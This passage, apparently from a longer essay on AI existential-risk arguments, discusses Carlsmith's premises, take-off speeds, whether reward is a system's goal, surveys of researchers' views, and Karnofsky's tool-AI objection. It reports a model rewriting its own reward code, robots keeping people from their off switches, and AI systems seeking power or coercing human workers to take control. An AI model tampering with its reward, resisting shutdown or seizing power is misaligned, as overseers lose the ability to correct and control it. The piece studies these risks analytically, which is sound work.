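Müller and Cannon introduce the risk argument with a 1965 passage by I. J. Good. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Müller and Cannon call their first premise, about superintelligent AI escaping human control, the "singularity claim". Readers who think runaway self-improvement is science fiction may therefore reject the argument at its first step.

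Müller and Cannon did not invent this emphasis. They quote Bostrom's comparison, in *Superintelligence*, of people facing an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb. But Carlsmith's six premises do not mention one. He distinguishes five ideas that people often combine under the name "take-off", the transition from one level of AI capability to a much higher and riskier one:

- *Fast take-off*: the transition happens very quickly.
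- *Discontinuous take-off*: it happens much faster than past trends would have predicted.
- *Concentrated take-off*: it leaves one group, or one AI system, far ahead of everyone else.
- *Intelligence explosion*: AI helps to improve AI, and this feedback causes explosive growth.
- *Recursive self-improvement*: a particular system repeatedly improves itself.

Carlsmith thinks all five could affect the level of risk, but he assumes none of them. For example, progress could be fast without departing from past trends, and many companies could share in it.

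Suppose companies spend twenty years handing over more and more of their work to AI systems, while no system rewrites itself and no company gets far ahead. Carlsmith thinks people would be in a precarious position if nearly all the most capable systems were seeking power in unintended ways and were responsible for most scientific and economic growth. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have little power over what people do even though no single person rules the world.

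A critic can accept all this and still argue that slow progress would make the problem much easier to solve. Carlsmith quotes Ben Garfinkel, who expects people to notice dangerous failures well before they become catastrophic if progress is gradual. People would then presumably stop building systems that fail this way and have time to work on solutions.

Carlsmith agrees that early failures, which he calls "warning shots", would be valuable, but he doubts they would be enough. Developers might correct only the behavior they saw. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would notice, so failures could become rarer even if the systems were no safer. And some companies might continue despite the warnings. He points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s,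 yet the problem remains unsolved.

The 2026 expert panel's forecasts fit the view that rapid progress increases the risk but isn't necessary for it. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and the median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was still 2%. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks, and the estimate was 10%. The scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes by 2030 and how quickly it gets there, so we can't attribute the whole difference between the estimates to speed.

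By 2026 AI systems were also doing some of the work of AI research, which makes Good's feedback loop more plausible than it was when Carlsmith published his report in 2021. But AI's ability to do research tasks does not by itself show that an explosion is coming. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 50 days' worth of the work almost instantly. The project still takes about 50 days, so it goes only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to eliminate 90 of the 100 days, including any time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

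In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median researcher gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Carlsmith warns that feedback loops can die out, for example if each improvement is harder to find than the last. A measured increase in the overall rate of AI progress would therefore be better evidence of an explosion than a count of the tasks AI can do.

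If AI greatly speeds up research, people will have less time between the first warning shots and the arrival of dangerous systems. But Carlsmith's six premises could be true even without that speedup.

### Reward as a supposed goal

Both critics and supporters often assume that a system trained with rewards wants reward. A critic may conclude that the system would be harmless because it could give itself the highest possible score and do nothing else, while a supporter may conclude that it would take over the world to protect its score. Müller and Cannon similarly write that someone sets a reward function and the system then optimizes for it.

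Alex Turner challenged this assumption in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Suppose engineers are training a robot to take out the trash. When it drops a bag in the bin, the training program records a reward of 1 and adjusts the robot's neural network to make similar actions more likely in similar situations. The robot may never detect the number. After thousands of repetitions, its goal might be to get trash into the bin, or it might just have a habit of carrying bags along a certain path.

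In this account, reward shapes a system much as a breeder shapes sheepdogs. The breeder chooses which dogs have puppies, and over many generations this produces dogs that are eager to herd sheep. The dogs don't have to want the breeder's approval or know anything about breeding.

Turner's point does not apply to AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes its reward signal by definition. Müller and Cannon cite work that uses AIXI as a general model of intelligent behavior, but what is true of AIXI may not be true of a neural network trained with rewards.

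Still, a trained system could come to want reward. Suppose engineers reward a system for writing programs that pass automatic tests. Of 100 tests, 95 are accurate and 5 mistakenly reject correct programs. A system that tries to write correct programs will pass 95, while one that works out what the tests check and tries to pass them could pass all 100. Training would then favor the goal of passing the tests, which is very close to wanting reward.

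This can happen only if the system has some information about how it is scored and tries to exploit it during training. Otherwise the reward has no such behavior to strengthen. Simple robots don't meet these conditions, but language models trained on text about AI training might.

Researchers at Anthropic reported some evidence of this in 2024. They trained a language model on a series of tasks in which it could get a high score by cheating, starting with flattery. When they then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, it rewrote the code to increase its reward in fewer than 1% of trials, although nobody had trained it to do that. The experiment shows that a model can learn to tamper with the source of its reward, but not that it wanted reward for its own sake, since it may have learned a general habit of cheating.

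The risk argument applies whether a system wants reward or the outcome it was rewarded for. A system that wants reward may have a reason to stop people from changing how they score it, just as other systems may have a reason to protect their goals. But engineers need to know which one a system wants in order to predict its behavior. One test would be to tell the trash robot, if it could understand, that it will now earn reward for leaving the bags where they are. It should leave them if it wants reward and keep carrying them out if it wants the trash in the bin.

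## How common the misreadings are, and when the charge is wrong

Nobody has measured how many people misread the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. Several studies report how many AI researchers know the terms, how worried they are and what objections they raise. These studies don't measure misreading, because a researcher can recognize a term without understanding it or reject an argument they understand. Cooper's two small polls on the meaning of orthogonality come closest to a direct measurement, but they were inconclusive.

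### Who knows the terms

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of the 1,090 people invited by email. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Two thirds of the respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship program in Cambridge.

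Respondents rated how well they knew certain terms, on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well".

| Term | Knew it well or fairly well | Knew a little | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than people) | 23% | 19% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 16% | 63% |
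| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 8% | 15% | 77% |

Field's abstract says that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and at least 37% had heard of it.

Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. So people can agree that researchers should be concerned without accepting the risk argument.

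Many respondents also accepted something like instrumental convergence without knowing its name. About 51% agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI. This wording is closer to the common misreading than to Bostrom's thesis. A researcher who thinks machines will have reasons to survive, but no drive to survive, would not know how to answer. The survey's glossary also overstates the thesis. It defines instrumental convergence as a tendency to pursue certain subgoals "regardless of their primary objectives", while Bostrom claims only that this holds for a wide range of goals.

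### Familiarity and concern

The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with the safety terms. People who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well were less likely than others to think that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own (29% versus 41%). Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

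The correlation between knowing the term and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The direction of causation is also unclear. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who work on it know the terms because of their job.

A hypothetical survey shows how much the second group could matter. Suppose 100 people take it, and 10 of them are safety researchers who all know the term and all think the risks are serious. Of the other 90, 10 know the term and 80 don't, and half of each group think the risks are overstated. Then 25% of the people who know the term (5 of 20) think the risks are overstated, compared with 50% of those who don't (40 of 80), even though learning the term has changed nobody's mind.

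Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. The first correlation doesn't prove that skeptics only need to read more about safety, any more than this one proves that worried people only need to read more about machine learning.

The survey included an experiment in which each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Stuart Russell. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

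*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the opposite pattern in a group at Harvard, where people who knew more about the arguments were on average less worried after the event than people who knew less. Beforehand, how much people had heard about the arguments did not predict how high they put the risk. They then heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares and a longer conversation that included counterarguments. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

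Ten experts are too few to establish much. Soares also co-wrote the survey, and some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with him. But the results are a good reason not to assume that more knowledge always brings more concern.

### What researchers say when they hear the argument

In early 2022, Vael Gates explained the arguments to 97 AI researchers and asked what they thought. Shermohammed and Gates (2023), in *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, found that 76% had heard of AI safety but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. These figures are out of date because the interviews took place months before ChatGPT came out, but the researchers' reasons for disagreeing are still useful.

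Gates asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or limiting them, and that this would be dangerous. Opinion was split. The most common objections were that nobody would design a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) that made such incentives a problem, and that people or other AI systems would monitor the AI. LeCun made much the same points in 2019.

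The second is a substantive objection, but the first could be either that or a misreading. A researcher who expects designers to notice the incentive and counteract it has understood the argument. The answer is a misreading if the researcher thinks the incentive can exist only if somebody writes it into the loss function, because the main point of instrumental convergence is that ordinary goals create it. The analysts put both kinds of answer in the same category, so the totals don't show how many researchers meant each.

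Researchers were also split on whether highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and whether this would be dangerous. Those who disagreed often said that testing would catch the problems, that perfect alignment is unnecessary, or that people aren't perfectly aligned with one another either. None of these objections depends on attributing feelings or malice to machines.

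Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. This suggests that a long conversation can affect people more than a short passage. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers who agreed to talk may have been unusually open to the subject.

Gates and Collin Burns then tried to find out which introductions worked best. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, 28 machine learning researchers rated eight readings and talks for how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them. They preferred technical pieces by other machine learning researchers, and liked Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI least. Several complained about philosophical approaches and speculation, and wanted empirical evidence.

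Carlsmith gives one of the most careful versions of the risk argument, so readers who avoid philosophy may see only looser versions that are easier to misread. But the study did not test whether anyone understood the material. A commenter also pointed out that some of the better-liked pieces were less insistent about existential risk, so researchers may have been rating the conclusions as much as the explanations.

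### People who understand each other and still disagree

If misreading were the main cause of disagreement, people who came to understand each other should mostly agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 test of this. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven skeptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with one another. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant put in 31.

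Both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, but the skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, partly for reasons unrelated to the skeptics. Three of the six who lowered their estimates cited growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public.

The participants disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behavior. The Forecasting Research Institute calls this moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the explanation for the disagreement. That evidence comes from people who worked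 hard to understand the other side, so it tells us little about someone who has only read a headline.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied people who had made no such effort. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI, then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. About 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about facts, 11% were about values, and only about 4% were about definitions.

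The figure for definitions would probably be higher if the guests had mostly been using the same words for different things. But it does not measure misreading, because a guest can also misread a claim about causes. Koçak and colleagues list the optimistic argument that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because people design it and it did not evolve. LeCun and Zador made this argument in *Scientific American*, and it misses Bostrom's point. It appeared six times among the arguments for 87 optimistic conclusions, or about 7% if each use supported a different conclusion. Some guests who used it may only have meant that designers will choose safe goals, which would be a substantive objection.

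### What a proper measurement would need

Someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence cannot have misread it, and may have worked out the same idea independently. To measure how common misreadings are, researchers would have to show people an author's own words and test how they interpret the passage.

For example, they could give participants Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence and ask which of these sentences he is committed to:

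- Advanced AI will value its own survival for its own sake.
- An AI that does not value its own survival may still have a reason to avoid being switched off.
- Every intelligent agent will try to gain power.

Only the second sentence is correct. Participants would then say whether they accept the thesis and why. Someone who chose the first sentence and rejected the thesis because machines have no instincts would count as having misread it. Someone who chose the first sentence but objected that engineers will keep AI systems under control would also have misunderstood Bostrom, but their objection wouldn't depend on the misunderstanding. Supporters should take the test too, since one who chose the third sentence would be defending an overstated version of the thesis.

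### The cost of dismissing an argument too early

Suppose a doctoral student who is new to alignment research reads that AI may develop a survival drive. She thinks this is silly, because nobody would build a machine that is afraid to die. To show how easy the problem is to avoid, she decides to train a delivery robot that is rewarded for every parcel it delivers but not for staying switched on.

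The student's robot is in the same position as Russell's coffee robot. If it is clever enough to understand its off switch, it can deliver more parcels by keeping people away from the switch. The student has rejected a claim Bostrom never made and proposed a solution that his actual claim shows to be inadequate. She could spend a summer on experiments to learn something she could have read in an afternoon.

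If she had read the argument first, she could have used the same robot to answer a more useful question that nobody can answer from Bostrom's paper, such as whether a robot trained to accept shutdown in one warehouse would still accept it in another.

Misreading can also keep people out of the field. Of the 55 researchers who discussed with Gates whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of them said they would need more knowledge, a more specific question or some incentive. A researcher who thinks alignment is about robots that hate people is unlikely to consider working on it.

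### Karnofsky and tool AI

The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because nobody records the objections that people were too embarrassed to raise. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, nearly kept quiet about his own objection. He first heard the case for AI risk in 2007 from people connected with the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He did not see why they assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, but he felt unqualified to judge.

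In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) finally set out his objection in full. He complained that some supporters had dismissed his doubts as "layman's misunderstandings", and said he had long suspected they might be right.

His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the user the best one. It does not drive the car. Karnofsky called software like this a *tool*, and described the difference from an agent in two steps:

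1. Both work out which action would score highest on some measure, using the data they have.
2. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action.

He argued that if programmers can separate the two steps, they can build a very intelligent system and leave out the instruction to act. The system would have no reason to deceive anyone, because it would not be explaining its plans to achieve some further goal. He thought this should be the default picture of advanced AI, since most software already worked that way. He also thought it would be much safer than releasing an agent with a carefully designed goal. He expected releasing such an agent to end in disaster more than 90% of the time, even if 100 brilliant people had checked the design.

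The charge that Karnofsky had misread the answer to his objection was unfair, because nobody had published that answer. Supporters often referred him to Omohundro's 2008 paper, but he pointed out that it defines an AI as a system with goals that it tries to achieve by acting in the world. The paper therefore assumes what he doubted. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, replied to a draft of the criticism that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or wrong in ways the institute had never clearly explained in writing. He put the point about tools in the second group.

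Yudkowsky then argued in a long reply that "explain the plan to the user" sounds simple in English but is hard to specify. An AI might recommend a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, and no one could check whether it would work. Programmers could tell the AI to prefer plans that people understand, but this might lead to new problems. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI tells him that he will certainly die soon. He then kills himself, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

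Yudkowsky also denied that software usually waits for approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell far too quickly for anyone to check each order. He added that many respected people had proposed different "obvious" solutions to AI risk, and hardly any of them had thought of tool AI. He concluded that the institute had not been negligent in failing to discuss it.

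These replies showed that building a safe tool would be harder than Karnofsky had suggested, but not that he had misread the argument. The argument requires AI systems that make and carry out plans, and he had asked why people would build them. Carlsmith later made this a separate premise about incentives and gave it a probability of 80%, so he also thought it could be false.

By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he writes that he had taken the lack of support from AI experts as a sign that they had strong counterarguments, and had guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got the impression that most AI researchers had not thought much about the subject. He also found the criticisms of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*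 (2014) unconvincing, and none of the AI researchers he saw discussing the book used his argument about tools.

He also learned more about reinforcement learning, which made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools. Deep learning, the method of training large neural networks, made him less confident that people would see how a system had reached its answers. He had recognized both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

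In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) attributed his change of mind mainly to new observations and did not think he had misunderstood the basic logic in 2012. People are not always good judges of why they changed their minds, but he had described the disputed premise clearly in 2012, which supports his account. He also expressed sympathy for people who still held his old view.

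Karnofsky had therefore deferred too much in two ways. He had assumed that his doubts about agents came from ignorance, although nobody had answered them in print. He had also trusted that experts had good reasons to ignore AI risk, when most of them seemed to have given it little thought.

Later events supported part of each side's argument. Language models first became popular as something close to Karnofsky's tools, answering questions and leaving people to act on the answers. Companies then connected the same models to email accounts and computers and sold them as agents. Karnofsky was right that a very useful AI need not act on its own, but people still built agents after they had such tools.

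Karnofsky's criticism did not make him an outcast either. According to LessWrong's *Holden Karnofsky*, it became the site's most upvoted article to that point, and he joined Anthropic in January 2025. That July he said in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025) that a leading AI company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures for others to copy. A less well-known critic might have given up when supporters told him he had misunderstood.

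### How to sort a doubt

Four steps are usually enough to tell a misreading from a substantive objection:

1. Quote the claim, and note who made it.
2. Name the premise that the doubt denies.
3. Ask whether the argument needs that premise. One way is to remove it and see whether the conclusion still follows.
4. If the argument does need it, find the best reply and see how much of the doubt is left.

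Anyone who accuses a critic of misreading should be able to complete the first three steps. Karnofsky's opponents would have failed at the third because their argument depended on the premise he denied.

A reader might say that people disagree too much about values for an AI to be aligned with "human values", so worrying about misalignment makes no sense. She could quote Field's glossary, which describes alignment as "ensuring AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests", and object that there is no one set of values for the systems to pursue.

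She has a point against that definition. But Carlsmith's risk argument depends on AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended, and on the resulting loss of human power being a catastrophe. Neither premise requires a single set of human values. Two political parties that disagree about taxes, religion and war can both object to a machine that cancels all future elections. Her doubt therefore fails as an objection to the risk argument at the third step, though she can still ask the separate question of whose values a well-behaved AI should follow.

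Another reader says that even a superintelligent AI would need people to run power stations, mine metals and repair machines, so it could not safely turn against us. He doubts Carlsmith's fifth premise, that power-seeking by AI systems will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Carlsmith's argument does require that AI systems could take control while they depend on human workers, unless that dependence ends first.

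The best reply is that an AI could depend on workers without being controlled by them, just as kings depended for food on farmers who did not rule them. It could pay or threaten the workers, or hide from them who was giving the orders. And once robots could do the mining and repairs, it would not need the workers at all.

The first part shows that being needed does not guarantee people any power, but it does not show that AI systems could keep control if millions of workers noticed and refused to cooperate. The second part depends on how soon machines can do physical work without human help. Some of the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project expected many tasks to still require people, and thought AI would need strong physical abilities as well as intelligence to do severe harm. The skeptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450,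 while the worried group's was 2045.

The reader's doubt therefore stands. It is a good reason to put a lower probability on permanent disempowerment while AI systems rely on people who could refuse to work for them, though it doesn't contradict either of Bostrom's theses. The doubt would lose most of its force if factories could build, power and repair their own robots without human workers.
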